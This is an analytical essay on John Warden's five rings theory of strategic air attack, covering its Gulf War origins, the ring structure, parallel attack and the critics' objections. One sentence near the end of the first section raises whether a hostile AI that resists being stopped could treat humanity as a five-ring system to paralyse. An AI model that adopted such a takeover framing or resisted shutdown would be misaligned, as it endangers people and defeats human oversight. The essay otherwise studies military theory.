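# The five rings model and the concept of the enemy as a system

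## Where the five rings theory came from

John A. Warden III, a colonel in the US Air Force, developed the five rings model, a theory of war, in the late 1980s. It treats an adversary as a system with five kinds of parts, which Warden drew as concentric circles: leadership at the center, then organic essentials such as energy and food, then infrastructure, population and, on the outside, fielded forces. Before the age of aircraft, most strategists had concentrated on the outermost circle, the army blocking their way. Warden wanted to start at the center and use aircraft to attack many parts of the system at almost the same time, so that the adversary would either give in or become unable to act as a whole. He called the second outcome strategic paralysis. The theory shaped the American air campaign against Iraq in 1991, and officers and scholars have argued about it ever since.

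### From a thesis to a war plan

Before he wrote theory, Warden flew 266 combat missions in Southeast Asia as a forward air controller, a pilot who finds targets and directs strikes onto them, according to the biographical note in Warden (1988), *The Air Campaign*. He later worked on plans for the Persian Gulf at the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff in the Pentagon, and commanded a fighter wing in Germany. The book began in 1986 as a thesis at the National War College, according to HistoryNet, and National Defense University Press published it in August 1988. It is a guide for officers planning an air war across a whole theater. Its central advice is to find the enemy's center of gravity, which Warden took to be the point where an attack is most likely to be decisive.

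The book gives no method for finding that point, and the rings were Warden's attempt to supply one. *John Boyd and John Warden* (Fadok, 1995) dates them to the late fall of 1988, when Warden was working for the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for operations and wanted a way to sort centers of gravity.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, Warden was the Air Staff's director of warfighting concepts and oversaw a planning cell called Checkmate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instant Thunder*. Days earlier, Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, had rehearsed a similar war with a plan that gave aircraft a supporting role. They would slow the invader until ground troops arrived, and strikes across the border would come last. The same magazine's *The Strategy of Desert Storm* reports that the instruction on one exercise slide, written by the command's air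 commander, Lieutenant General Charles Horner, was to "Build a hose and point it" where the ground commander needed it.

On 8 August, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led Central Command, asked the Air Force for help with a strategic air campaign, and Checkmate started work, according to the chronology in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gulf War*. Warden briefed Schwarzkopf two days later. The plan, Instant Thunder, called for six days of air strikes meant primarily to cut Saddam Hussein's control of the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists air defenses, airfields and telecommunications among the targets. West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, names electricity, retail petroleum and weapons of mass destruction as the plan's centers of gravity. Warden insisted that destroying them would leave the Iraqi leadership unable to resist American policy.

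For the first month of the crisis, Instant Thunder was the only offensive option Schwarzkopf had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). After more forces arrived, planners made it part of a larger plan. The air campaign that opened on 17 January 1991 had four overlapping phases, in which aircraft struck strategic targets inside Iraq, suppressed air defenses in Kuwait and southern Iraq, attacked Iraqi ground units and, at the end, supported advancing coalition troops.

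The final plan was partly Warden's. In the foreword to Davis's *On Target* (2002), an official Air Force history, the Air Force Historian Richard Hallion writes that Warden's precepts were the foundation of the offensive plan. He adds that Horner's command adopted the plan's targeting philosophy but made many changes to allow for new targets and a larger force before using it. The U.S. Air Force survey lists Instant Thunder as one of five influences on the final plan, along with the president's objectives, the earlier plans to defend Saudi Arabia, the overall theater plan and the working methods of Horner's staff. It also found that the planners had put great effort into the first 48 hours and prepared the last two phases in surprisingly little detail, which suggests that many of them shared Warden's confidence that the opening blow would be enough.

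Warden, quoted by Fadok, said of the war that "the facts validated the theory." The war supports the theory only weakly, because attacks on the Iraqi army ran alongside the strategic strikes for weeks and a ground offensive followed. The victory therefore does not show what the strategic strikes would have achieved alone.

Warden published the theory after the Gulf War, which he had helped plan. His essay "Air Theory for the Twenty-first Century", which uses that war as its main example, appeared in 1994. Schneider and Grinter included it in *Battlefield of the Future* alongside a critical reply. A companion essay, "The Enemy as a System", followed in the Air Force's *Airpower Journal* in the spring of 1995.

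### Systems, levels and precision

A system is a set of parts that depend on one another. Analysts call the parts nodes and the connections between them links. In Warden's account of how an army is supplied, fuel and ammunition collect in one or two places, go from there to two or four more, and so on until they reach the troops. The depots are nodes, and the roads and convoys between them are links. If a raid destroys one of the first depots, every unit further down the chain runs short, even if no bomb fell near it.

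Warden also needed a way to distinguish decisions by scale, so *The Air Campaign* divides war into four levels. At the grand strategic level, a country decides whether to fight, with which allies and for what kind of peace. The strategic level covers the overall conduct of the war, such as the Allied decision in the Second World War to put Europe ahead of the Pacific. At the operational level, a commander uses the available forces to conduct a campaign, as Dwight Eisenhower did in Western Europe. At the tactical level, opposing forces meet over specific objectives, such as taking a particular hill.

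These levels affect each other. Warden complained that people called raids on an enemy's homeland "strategic" as though they belonged to a separate war. Allied bombing of Germany had forced the Luftwaffe to concentrate on defending German cities, which left the skies over the Normandy landings almost clear of German aircraft. But bombing German industry had made little immediate difference to the generals fighting in North Africa.

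Strategic attack, in the sense relevant to the five rings, is meant to achieve the aims of a war directly, without first defeating the enemy's forces in the field. For most of history this was rarely possible. Colonel Richard Szafranski writes in his reply to Warden in Schneider and Grinter's volume that an attacker could not reach the sovereign in the castle without first beating the army outside. Aircraft could fly over the army, but for decades they needed huge numbers of bombs to hit a target.

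Precision weapons, bombs and missiles accurate enough for one to do the work of many, removed much of that difficulty. Warden wanted them to strike exactly where they were aimed and affect only what they were supposed to affect. He believed they had turned war from a matter of probability into one of certainty. By his count, defeating Iraq at every level had required hits on about 12,000 aimpoints. Since he thought all countries look much alike at the strategic and operational levels, he concluded that planners could forecast how many weapons any enemy's defeat would take. That is a large inference, because planners can be nearly certain of destroying a building without knowing what the government will do afterward.

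### Three ways to make an enemy comply

Warden sees war as a way to get something an opponent does not want to give up. "Air Theory for the Twenty-first Century" reduces the ways of doing this to three: inflicting more losses than the opponent will accept, paralyzing the opponent so that it cannot resist, or destroying it.

The first way, imposed cost, assumes that leaders weigh costs against benefits. Warden asks the reader to imagine running a drug cartel. An enemy credibly threatens to empty your bank accounts, cut off your mountain retreat, wreck your cocaine plant and reduce your house to rubble unless you stop selling in one country. Warden thinks anyone remotely rational would agree at once, because losing the cartel would also mean losing the chance of a comfortable retirement. If only some of the threats seem likely, the boss bargains and perhaps offers to sell less. Warden grants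 that nobody can know exactly what it will take to make an enemy give in, since organizations react to the same pressure in endlessly different ways, but he thinks a rough estimate is possible.

Warden saw a further weakness of imposed cost in Iraq. A leader who does not know what he is losing has no reason to give in. Warden believed that Saddam Hussein might have sued for peace on the first morning if he had understood the damage, but the opening strikes had disrupted the communications that would have carried the reports. American planners had intended to send him accurate accounts of each attack, but for various reasons they failed to do so. Warden's remedy is to keep the enemy informed. But imposed cost needs a leader who can see the damage and still give orders, and the surest way to paralyze an enemy takes both abilities away.

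Paralysis works on the organization whether or not its leader is persuaded. In the cartel example, suppliers and street dealers stop hearing from headquarters. Money and stocks run short, nobody protects them from competitors, and they soon look for another cartel or another line of work. The cartel can no longer sell its drugs, and nearly everyone who worked for it is unharmed. If the boss is out of reach, an attacker can attack something else the organization needs, such as its finances. This is slower and less certain, since the organization will search furiously for a replacement.

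The same reasoning applies to an army. General George Patton's Third Army depended on speed in 1944. Warden argues that if the Germans had cut off its fuel, it would have survived as "a slow, slogging beast" and posed a very different threat. Fadok sees cost and paralysis as related because partial paralysis hurts the leadership now, and the threat of total paralysis adds to the pressure.

Warden discusses destruction in only a few lines and does not return to it. He calls it rare in history, hard to carry out and full of moral concerns, and he thinks its unintended consequences normally make it of little use. Those reasons suit a state that wants a concession, since it gains little by destroying the only people able to make one. They would matter less to an attacker who only wanted the enemy gone.

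### What Warden inherited, and who disagrees

Much of Warden's theory drew on older ideas, and he acknowledged some of his sources. J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer who wrote on strategy after the First World War, had argued that an army's strength lies in its organization, which its brain controls, and that a "shot through the head" is better than a slow bleed from many small wounds. Fadok reports that Warden read Fuller's book on Alexander the Great as a cadet and took from it the idea of defeating an army through its command. The other main source was the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained American airmen between the world wars. Its instructors taught that a modern economy is a web in which the loss of a few vital elements disables the rest. In August 1941 former instructors wrote that theory into the American plan for bombing Germany, with power, transport and oil as the primary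 targets. West finds the two theories more alike than different, since both select vital points systematically and rely on aircraft to reach them past the enemy's army. But the School expected hardship to break civilian morale until public clamor forced the government to sue for peace, whereas Warden thought morale too hard to predict and aimed at the leaders, who alone could concede. That is why Fadok calls Warden's targeting more political than economic. Both theories might pick the same power station, but the School would bomb it to stop the factories and wear down the public, while Warden would bomb it to affect what the leadership can or will do.

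Szafranski doubted that the result deserved to be called a new theory. He pointed out in Schneider and Grinter's book that American nuclear war plans had provided for simultaneous attack long before the rings became fashionable. He thought the approach was useful against smaller industrial states but was dubious about using it against guerrillas or terrorists.

Other critics picture the enemy differently. John Boyd, a retired Air Force fighter pilot, held that an enemy has many hubs and draws its strength from the connections among them, so an attacker should cut those connections. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, from whom Warden took the term center of gravity, looked for a single hub on which everything else depends, and his readers still dispute what kind of thing that is. The political scientist Robert Pape argues for denial, in which air power coerces a state by making its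 military plan fail. This approach returns the focus to the enemy's forces.

Another objection is that an enemy is an adaptive system, which changes its structure or behavior in response to what is done to it. Fadok quotes Eliot Cohen, who directed the Gulf War survey, as warning that analysis like Warden's treats the enemy as "a passive collection of targets".

The disagreements concern four questions. The first is whether a state that loses its leaders stops functioning, or replaces them and carries on. The second is whether an attacker who had paralyzed an enemy could tell that they had done so. The third is whether much better modeling could make an enemy's reactions predictable, or whether some would remain unpredictable under any model. The fourth is whether a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims against human interests and acts to prevent people from stopping it, could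 treat humanity as a system of five rings.

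## Warden's case that every enemy has the same five parts

All four disputes depend on how much a planner can know about an enemy in advance. Warden thought a planner could know a great deal, even before knowing who the enemy will be. In his essay in Schneider and Grinter, he argues that every system of living things has about the same structure and only the details vary. A planner who understands the general structure can start work on any opponent and then look for the details that matter.

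### The five rings and their order

Warden compares a human body, a state, a drug cartel and an electric company, which seem to have little in common. In each he finds something that directs the system, something it takes in or converts to keep going, something that ties it together, a population that makes it work and a defense against harm.

| Ring | Body | State | Drug cartel | Electric company |
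|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Brain, with eyes and nerves | Government, with its communications and security | Cartel boss, with communications and security | Central control |
| Organic essentials | Food and oxygen, and the organs that convert them | Energy (including food) and money | Supply of coca and the means to process it | Heat or water power coming in, electricity going out |
| Infrastructure | Blood vessels, bones and muscles | Roads, airfields and factories | Roads, air routes and sea lanes | Transmission lines |
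| Population | Cells | People | Growers, processors and distributors | Workers |
| Fielded forces | White blood cells | Armed forces, police and firefighters | Street soldiers | Repair crews |

The leadership ring includes more than the leader. In the body it also includes the eyes and nerves, and in a government it includes communications, because neither a brain nor a government can direct anything without receiving information and sending orders. In Warden's terms, an attack that cuts a government's communications is an attack on the leadership ring, even if every minister survives.

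Organic essentials are mostly forms of energy, plus whatever converts one form into another. A body turns food into movement, and a cartel turns coca into cocaine. Warden lists both the electricity that the electric company sells and the heat or water power it uses, so the ring covers what a system produces as well as what it consumes.

Infrastructure ties the parts together. Warden puts a state's factories here, although a factory also converts one thing into another and could as easily go with the essentials. The table therefore leaves some choices to the planner. The population ring is simpler and holds the people, or cells, that make the system function.

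The outermost ring protects the rest. Warden puts firefighters and repair crews in it along with soldiers, which shows that he has protection in mind more than combat. He describes an army as the shield or spear of a system and points out that in a fight between two people, neither person's real aim is to destroy the other's shield. The Air Force still presents his idea this way. Self (2024), introducing an Air University podcast with Warden, describes military forces as parts of a much larger whole.

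The comparison shows that the parts of very different systems can fit under the same five headings, but not that those parts behave alike. Warden's account of how a cartel collapses depends on drug dealers switching to other cartels, but a cell cannot leave one body and join another. Many organizations also have rules for replacing a leader, while a body cannot grow a new brain.

Warden then redraws the table as concentric circles, which add an order of importance. He puts leadership at the center mainly because leaders can change the whole system. The head of a cartel, for example, can alter it considerably, while a street soldier guarding a dealer has almost no effect on it. Warden also thinks the purpose of war is to make an enemy agree to something, which only its leadership has the power to do. He concludes that planners should work from the inside outward.

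These arguments explain why leaders are at the center and soldiers at the edge, but not the order of the three rings in between, for which Warden's reasons are mostly practical. A country has fairly few large power stations and refineries, and they are fragile. It has many more roads, bridges and railways, and traffic can often take another route. Its people are too numerous to attack directly, moral objections aside, and in a police state they may suffer terribly before they turn on their rulers. The rings are therefore ordered roughly by how much effect a little damage has, with the largest effect at the center.

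Readers disagree about how strict this order is. Fadok reads the rings as running in descending order of importance to how the system works. The Air Force's reading guide to *Airpower Reborn*, a collection edited by John Andreas Olsen with a chapter by Warden, says that ranking the inner rings above the outer ones mischaracterizes the model. The guide describes the rings as groups of targets that help planners see how parts of an enemy affect one another, and says planners choose among them by working backward from the future they want.

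Warden seems to treat starting at the center as a strong default that a planner needs a reason to abandon. He writes in his essay that the most important centers of gravity depend on the effect the attacker wants, which suggests no fixed ranking. But he also writes that the best place to start is normally the center, and when he explains how to paralyze a cartel or an army, he begins there and moves outward only if the attacker can't reach the center.

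### Dividing the rings until a target appears

The five rings of a whole country are far too broad to attack, because a pilot needs a specific place to strike and a ring such as "organic essentials" is a category. Warden finds those places by dividing each ring into five smaller rings, then dividing those again if necessary.

The planner begins with the largest system that bears on the problem. Warden credits General Schwarzkopf with quickly seeing, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, that he had to deal first with Iraq as a state, even though the Iraqi army in Kuwait was the most visible problem. The planner then picks one part of that system, such as electricity within the organic essentials, and draws it as a five-ring system. The last column of Warden's table shows roughly what that drawing would contain. The planner repeats this step until he knows enough to act.

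The same method works on an enemy's forces. Warden reports that when planners later needed to understand the Iraqi army in Kuwait, they found the same five parts in it. He thought they could have continued the analysis down to a single soldier, who has about the same structure as his country.

The rings apply to more than what Warden calls strategic entities, which are self-contained systems that can set their own goals and have the means to pursue them. States, cartels and guerrilla organizations normally qualify. A soldier also has five rings, but he does not set the war's goals, so stopping him does not end the war.

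Dividing a country into five parts three times over gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 boxes, and a fourth round gives 625. The method's practical appeal is that a planner who chooses one ring at each stage looks at only five boxes per round, or 15 after three rounds. Warden observed that information about a state is practically infinite, and he wanted a filter that would quickly show planners what they did not know, so that they could search for that and ignore the rest.

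Warden called the process differentiation, a word he borrowed from calculus. Differentiating starts with a whole curve and finds its slope at a single point, while integrating adds up many small pieces to get a total. Warden used the word to describe working from the whole to its parts, without any calculation. He complained that military training starts officers at the lowest level and asks them to work upward, so they learn how to fight before they learn how to win. He wanted them to start with the whole enemy instead.

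A weakness of the method is that each step gives the planner five rings but no rule for choosing among them. Fadok says the planner keeps subdividing rings until the true center of gravity appears, but a planner can recognize it only if he already knows a good deal about how the enemy works. If he picks the wrong ring in the first round, later rounds will describe something unimportant in more and more detail. Fadok adds that a thorough analysis may find the vital point in a connection between rings, which a planner examining one ring at a time could easily overlook.

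### The cartel

Warden uses an imaginary drug cartel to show how an attacker can use the rings to choose what to threaten. The attacker threatens the boss's communications and house, which belong to the leadership ring, and his money and cocaine plant, which are organic essentials. The attacker does not need to threaten the growers or the street soldiers.

Warden expects the boss to give up one market rather than risk losing everything, because of two goals that Warden attributes to nearly every leader. The boss wants to survive, and he wants the cartel to survive in something close to its present form, since his own safety usually depends on it.

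The example depends largely on that gap between the demand and the threat. If the attacker demanded the end of the cartel, the boss would lose about as much by giving in as by refusing, and would have little reason to agree. Warden recognizes that the result also depends on the attacker. The boss might offer to suspend sales for a while, and the attacker might accept, because attackers are rarely willing to put in the time and effort needed for the best possible result.

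If the boss refuses, the attacker can use the same targets to paralyze the cartel. Warden expects suppliers and dealers who lose touch with headquarters to drift away soon, though not instantly. These people also have to eat and pay their bills, so they will leave if an attack on the cartel's finances stops their pay.

In both versions the cartel fails because its people can go elsewhere. The soldiers and officials of a state usually have fewer choices. If they lose contact with the capital, they may wait for orders or act on their own judgment, and a state whose officials stay at their posts is harder to paralyze than a cartel whose dealers have left. Warden suggests that losing an essential like electricity would affect a state much as losing money affects the cartel, and he asks readers to imagine the United States with no electricity. The prospect is alarming, but it does not show what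 the government would do next.

### Patton's Third Army

For a military example at the operational level, Warden asks the reader to imagine General Patton learning at a staff meeting in mid-September 1944 that all fuel deliveries to his army will stop in two days. Patton can order everyone forward until the tanks run dry, which would probably strand most of the army in positions nobody had planned to defend. Or he can slow down or halt while he still has enough fuel to choose good ground. He halts, because a last dash is unlikely to achieve anything final.

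Meanwhile, every officer and soldier who hears about the shortage starts to act on it, and units hoard what fuel they have. By the time Patton's formal order arrives, the army has already stopped, because thousands of people besides Patton have made their own decisions in response to the threat.

Here Warden describes an enemy whose reaction makes its position worse. People can also react in ways that help them. Patton might have taken fuel from most of his divisions and given it to one that could keep moving. A planner can use the five rings to see that fuel matters to an army, but not to predict whether its soldiers will hoard or share it.

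Warden returns to Patton's army to explain paralysis, this time starting at the center. To advance quickly, Patton needed to know where he was going, what his troops would meet there, where to send fuel and ammunition, and when to shift his ground and air forces. Warden argues that if the Germans had stopped him from gathering and passing on that information, his army could not have carried out rapid offensives, even with every tank intact.

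If the Germans could not blind Patton, they could move one ring outward and go after his fuel, perhaps by attacking the Red Ball Express, the truck convoys that carried supplies to the front. In Warden's argument, a fuel shortage could impose a cost that led Patton to decide going on was not worth it, or it could cause paralysis by leaving his vehicles unable to move. Paralysis does not depend on how Patton thinks, so Warden wanted planners to be ready to impose it if an enemy failed to respond to cost.

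The example also shows that paralysis is always relative to a task. Without fuel, Third Army could no longer advance quickly, but it could still defend the ground it held. Such a shortage might be enough for an opponent who only wants to stop an offensive, but it would not be enough for one who wants to drive the army out.

### When the leader is out of reach

Warden thinks all the effort in a war should go, directly or indirectly, toward changing the enemy leadership's mind. An attacker who cannot reach the leader can turn to targets in the other rings, such as money or fuel, but should still choose them for the pressure they put on him.

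Fadok explains the difference as one of degree. Destroying the leadership ring is supposed to paralyze the whole system, while a successful attack on another ring paralyzes part of it and puts unbearable pressure on the leader. An attacker who wanted the cartel boss to give in might go after his retirement money before a much larger coca crop, because he could replant the crop.

Fadok doubts that the leader's calculation always decides the matter. The population or the armed forces may decide differently from the leader, and the deciding factor may be something the whole society cares about. He also notes that the historians Martin van Creveld and John Keegan had recently questioned whether war is mainly a political instrument. If people fight for cultural reasons as well as political ones, a leader's consent may not be enough to stop them.

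Warden also leaves unclear who "the leader" is, often writing as though one person weighs costs and decides. Fadok raised this with him, using the political scientist Graham Allison's three explanations of government decisions: a single rational actor chooses, organizations follow their routines, or officials bargain. Warden answered that any of the three could describe the center ring and that dividing the ring would show which one fits. That is fair, but it makes the planner's job much harder, because when officials bargain, a strike that hurts one faction may strengthen a rival who wants to keep fighting.

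Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel who favors attacks on supply lines, makes a related objection in *The Five-Ring Circus* (2015). He argues that Warden assumes more centralization than even one-party dictatorships have. Modern governments spread their means of control widely because they could not function otherwise, so he thinks strategic paralysis is unlikely. Only cases in which leaders died or lost contact with their forces can settle this factual disagreement.

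### Physical and moral strength

Almost everything in Warden's examples is physical, such as fuel, money, buildings and communications. He defended that emphasis with a formula, which Fadok reports:

combat effectiveness = physical strength × moral strength

Moral strength here means the will to fight. Suppose physical and moral strength each run from 0 to 1. If an attack destroys all of a force's physical strength, its effectiveness is 0 × 1 = 0, even with perfect morale. If the attack destroys 70 percent, its effectiveness is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the much weaker force keeps fighting as long as its morale holds.

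The two quantities count equally in the formula, so an army with all its weapons and no will to fight also scores 1 × 0 = 0. Fadok notes that the Air Corps Tactical School had used a very similar formula for whole nations, multiplying their capability to make war by their will to resist. The School hoped bombing would reduce both. Warden concentrated on the physical side because he thought an attacker could know it. He told Fadok that with complete information about an enemy, he could in theory reduce its physical strength to zero, but said, "Morale, I know almost nothing about."

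But an attacker can safely ignore morale only if physical strength falls to zero. Suppose a force has full physical strength and morale of 0.6, so that its effectiveness, the product of the two, is 0.6. An attack then destroys 30 percent of its physical strength. If the attack also frightens the survivors and lowers morale to 0.4, effectiveness drops to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If it angers them and raises morale to 0.9, effectiveness is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, slightly higher than before the attack. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a planner who knows nothing about morale cannot tell whether partial damage has helped.

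Fadok sees a contradiction here, because reducing an enemy's physical strength to zero means annihilating it, the one way of making an enemy comply that Warden sets aside. If the attacker stops short of that, the enemy's moral strength still matters. Fadok cites Napoleon, who thought the moral side of war counted for three times as much as the physical.

A defender of Warden could reply that Fadok takes physical strength too literally. Without fuel, Third Army still has its tanks but almost no strength for a rapid advance. If physical strength means the ability to carry out a particular task, an attacker can remove nearly all of it without killing many people. Warden's idea of paralysis depends on this reading. The reading also limits what the formula can support, because the stranded army can still defend itself, and how hard it fights will depend largely on morale. The formula therefore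 helps Warden most when an attacker wants to prevent an action, such as an invasion, and least when a determined enemy already holds what the attacker wants back, as Iraq held Kuwait.

### The charge of reductionism

Some critics object to the whole approach as reductionist. Explaining something complicated by breaking it into simple parts can leave out whatever makes the whole behave as it does. Fadok finds some of this reductionism in Warden's theory, as in any systems analysis. He cites Eliot Cohen's complaint that such methods assume that the enemy resembles us and that technology, more than human nature, controls the outcome of wars. Cohen thought these assumptions discouraged planners from studying an opponent's language, politics and culture. Fadok also cites Colonel Pat Pentland, who argued that culture and society shape both an enemy's structure and the way it operates. Two states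 with identical entries in Warden's table might therefore respond quite differently to the same attack.

According to Fadok, Warden replied that the basic rings are only a "first order" analysis. In science, a first-order estimate includes the largest effects and leaves the smaller ones for later. Warden agreed that planners must study an enemy's politics, economy and society. He expected them to discover what was peculiar to that society, including how its parts affect one another, as they divided the rings further. Fadok largely accepts this and thinks critics who make the usual charge of oversimplification miss a "subtle holism" in the model.

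The reply is reasonable, but it requires giving up some of Warden's other claims. A first-order model can help a planner decide what to ask, but it cannot support Warden's conclusion that, because countries look much alike, planners can forecast how many weapons it will take to defeat any enemy. If the features that distinguish one society from another appear only in later rounds of analysis, planners cannot make that forecast until then. A first-order model must also include the largest effects from the beginning. If morale or culture is one of them, dividing the physical parts into smaller ones will not add it to the model.

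Even critics of the theory find the rings useful as a description. Pietrucha calls the model "a map, not a strategy" and thinks it has held up fairly well as a map, but he objects to the instruction to strike at the center. Colonel Szafranski, in Schneider and Grinter's volume, accepts Warden's claim that terrorist and insurgent organizations have distinct parts. But an attacker may be unable to find those parts or separate them from everything around them, and Szafranski thinks the model is then correct but "exquisitely irrelevant".

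In *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution* (1995), Riggins, an Air Force major, concluded that the five rings model would still work for a military built around information technology, provided that planners added information to it and correctly identified the kind of enemy and war they faced. Szafranski describes a later version of the theory that added information as a bolt running through all five rings and holding them together. He thought this undermined the original, because if information holds the whole system together, then it is the decisive center of gravity and an attacker should aim everything at it.

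### What the model assumes

Warden's advice to strike from the center outward depends on six assumptions.

1. **All organizations share this structure.** The parts must also be distinct enough for an attacker to find them and tell them apart.
2. **The order of importance is fixed, at least as a default.** Fadok's counterexample is a guerrilla movement that depends on popular support. Its center of gravity would lie in the population, and ground troops might be better placed than aircraft to separate the people from the guerrillas.
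3. **A leader decides by weighing costs.** Warden accepts that an enemy may weigh them differently from the attacker. He still needs the leader's decision to bind everyone else.
4. **Vital targets are few.** Warden put the number at a few hundred for a state. Fadok points out that an enemy with enough spare capacity might have no vulnerable center of gravity at all.
5. **Physical damage suffices.** It has to stop the enemy from acting whether or not its people still want to fight.
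6. **The enemy cannot react in time.** Warden expected near-simultaneous attacks to leave no chance for repair. Given that chance, the enemy could turn into a system that the planner has not analyzed.

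## The case for attacking every part at once

Warden proposed attacking an enemy too quickly for it to repair or adapt. In his essay in Schneider and Grinter's volume, he distinguishes serial from parallel attack. In a serial attack, the attacker strikes one or two targets, regroups and moves on to the next. In a parallel attack, the attacker strikes so many parts at nearly the same time that the system cannot defend or repair them. Warden compared this to death by a thousand cuts, in which no single cut is serious and deflecting a few does not save the victim.

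A defender under serial attack can respond effectively by moving fighters and guns to the most likely next target, sending every repair crew to the one factory that is burning, spreading out his production and striking back. Warden thought nearly all wars had been serial because commanders had no choice. Poor communications forced them to keep their men together, inaccurate weapons forced them to use many at once, and slow transport confined them to one or two places. Most of the enemy's country was relatively safe while the armies fought at its edge.

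The other main advocate of parallel attack was David Deptula, the Air Force officer who devised the master attack plan for the 1991 air campaign. In *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), he takes the terms "series" and "parallel" from electrical circuits. In a series circuit, current has to pass through each bulb to reach the next, while in a parallel circuit it reaches all of them at once. Earlier air campaigns worked like the series circuit, because bombers had to deal with warning radars, control centers, airfields and missile sites before they could safely reach the government offices or industries they wanted to hit.

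### What stealth and precision changed

Air forces could not fight a parallel war until the 1980s. In the Second World War, only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aimpoint. Deptula cites an Air Force calculation that B-17s needed about 9,000 bombs for a 90 percent chance of one hit on a small bunker. Since one target could occupy a thousand bombers, commanders attacked one industry at a time. The campaign against German ball-bearing and aircraft factories took seven months, the one against transport five and the one against oil six. While the bombers concentrated on one industry, the others recovered. In 1991, a single aircraft with one laser-guided bomb sometimes achieved the same result as a thousand-bomber raid.

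Accuracy alone was not enough, because radar-guided guns and missiles had also improved, and bombers needed large escorts to survive them. Stealth aircraft, which radar detects only at short range, needed far fewer escorts. Deptula compares two strikes from the opening hours of the Gulf War. Near Basra, planners sent 41 non-stealth aircraft against one target with three aimpoints, and only eight of them carried bombs. At the same time, they sent 20 F-117 stealth aircraft against 37 aimpoints in areas at least as well defended. The stealth force covered about 25 times as many aimpoints per aircraft.

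The 1991 Gulf War is only one favorable example, and just 9,000 or so of the roughly 220,000 bombs dropped in it were laser-guided. But the F-117s carried out a large share of the parallel attack, striking 43 percent of the targets on the master list while flying less than 2 percent of combat sorties.

Warden believed the new weapons were sufficient because a state has only a few hundred vital targets. He estimated that each has about ten aimpoints. Most of the targets are small, expensive, hard to repair and short of backups. At ten aimpoints each, 300 targets would require 3,000 accurate hits, a quarter of the 12,000 that Warden counted for the whole war against Iraq, including those against its army.

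Warden also calculated that the coalition hit three times as many targets in Iraq on the first day of the Gulf War as Eighth Air Force, the American heavy bomber force based in Britain, hit in Germany in all of 1943. Deptula's figures show a smaller difference. The plan for the first day listed 152 separate targets, besides army units and missile sites, and he counts 124 that Eighth Air Force attacked across Europe in 1942 and 1943 combined. Warden's ratio holds only if about 50 of those 124 were targets in Germany in 1943. Even by Deptula's count, the coalition planned to attack more targets in a day than the Eighth attacked in its first 17 months of bombing.

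### Controlling a target instead of destroying it

Deptula thought a third change mattered more than stealth or precision. Planners had to ask what they wanted a target to stop doing, rather than how to destroy it. He called this approach effects-based operations.

His main example is the Iraqi air defense system. In August 1990, intelligence officers knew of two underground centers that controlled it, and weapons experts calculated that destroying each would take eight F-117s. The planners had only 16, so those two targets would have used them all. Then analysts found two more centers, and each of the four had several smaller ones reporting to it. One of the planners pointed out that if a 2,000-pound bomb exploded at the far end of their own building, they might survive, but they would certainly leave. The Iraqi centers only had to stop working while the other aircraft flew past. By early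 September the plan assigned no more than two F-117 loads to any of the main centers, which freed the rest for other targets.

The two standards led to opposite conclusions about the electricity campaign. On 15 February 1991, an intelligence report concluded that the coalition had not met its objective because some power plants had not suffered the required percentage of damage. Baghdad had no power at the time, and the planners had already cut back their strikes on the grid because they wanted the electricity off, regardless of how many plants were still standing.

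Control of this kind takes less force than destruction, but it usually wears off sooner, because a staff that has fled an intact bunker can return to it instead of having to build another. In the air defense case, the planners used a quarter of the aircraft per center, so they got more disruption per aircraft if it lasted more than a quarter as long as the disruption from destroying the center. That makes control clearly the better choice for an attack meant to cover a single night, but whether it suits a paralysis meant to last for months depends on how fast the enemy recovers.

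### Strike rate and repair rate

To see how attack and recovery interact, suppose a system has 100 nodes and stops working when more than 40 are down. Each strike disables one working node, and each repair takes ten days. The defender has enough crews to repair every damaged node at once.

Under a steady attack, the number of nodes down levels off at the number of strikes per day multiplied by the days each repair takes. If each repair takes 10 days, two strikes a day will eventually keep 2 × 10 = 20 nodes down. Keeping more than 40 down requires more than 40 ÷ 10 = 4 strikes a day.

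| Attack | Nodes down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 strikes a day | Levels off at 20 | System never stops |
| 4 strikes a day | Levels off at 40 | System never stops |
| 5 strikes a day | Levels off at 50 | Stops on day 9 and stays stopped |
| 50 strikes on day 1, then none | 50 for ten days, then 0 | Stops for ten days |
| 50 strikes on day 1, then 5 a day | Never fewer than 50 | Stops on day 1 and stays stopped |

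Warden's case is strong if one compares two ways of delivering the same 50 strikes. They never stop the system when spread over 25 days, but stop it at once when delivered in a single day. However, the system starts again on day 11 unless the attacker keeps striking, and five strikes a day would have stopped it by day 9 without a large opening attack. Striking every part at once gives the attacker time, which may be all that is needed to get an army across a border or aircraft past a radar. Lasting paralysis requires the attacker to keep disabling nodes faster than the enemy can restore them.

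Warden would object that the example gives the defender too many repair crews, since he expected a parallel attack to overwhelm them. If the crews can handle only five nodes at a time, the 50 strikes stop the system for 20 days instead of 10. But the shortage also helps an attacker who makes only two strikes a day, because damage then accumulates faster than the crews can repair it, and the system stops on day 26. A shortage of crews therefore makes any attack more effective, and striking all at once has the greatest advantage over a slow attack when the enemy repairs quickly.

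Deptula recognized that the rate of attack mattered, and wrote that the coalition had attacked Iraqi systems too fast for Iraq to repair them, adapt or find alternatives. He also admitted that an attacker will usually have more aimpoints than aircraft, that intelligence is never complete and that an enemy may respond unexpectedly, so a parallel campaign may need several rounds and last for an unpredictable time. Because of clouds, the coalition had only 11 effective flying days in the first 23, according to a briefing to the secretary of defense on 9 February 1991.

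### Szafranski's objections

In Schneider and Grinter's book, Szafranski denies that the 1991 attacks were simultaneous. The coalition had to break Iraq's air defenses first, and it aimed its opening salvos at them. It then attacked other targets in sequence, though faster than in earlier wars, so Szafranski calls the campaign a compressed serial attack.

He concedes that compression can produce the effect of simultaneity, which removes most of the objection's force. In the example above, it makes no difference whether the 50 strikes land within a minute or over a whole day, because no repair is complete for ten days. An attack is parallel enough if it ends before the enemy's recovery becomes significant. The objection does correct Warden's language, since "parallel" describes speed relative to the enemy's, and the 1991 tempo could look serial against an enemy that adapts quickly.

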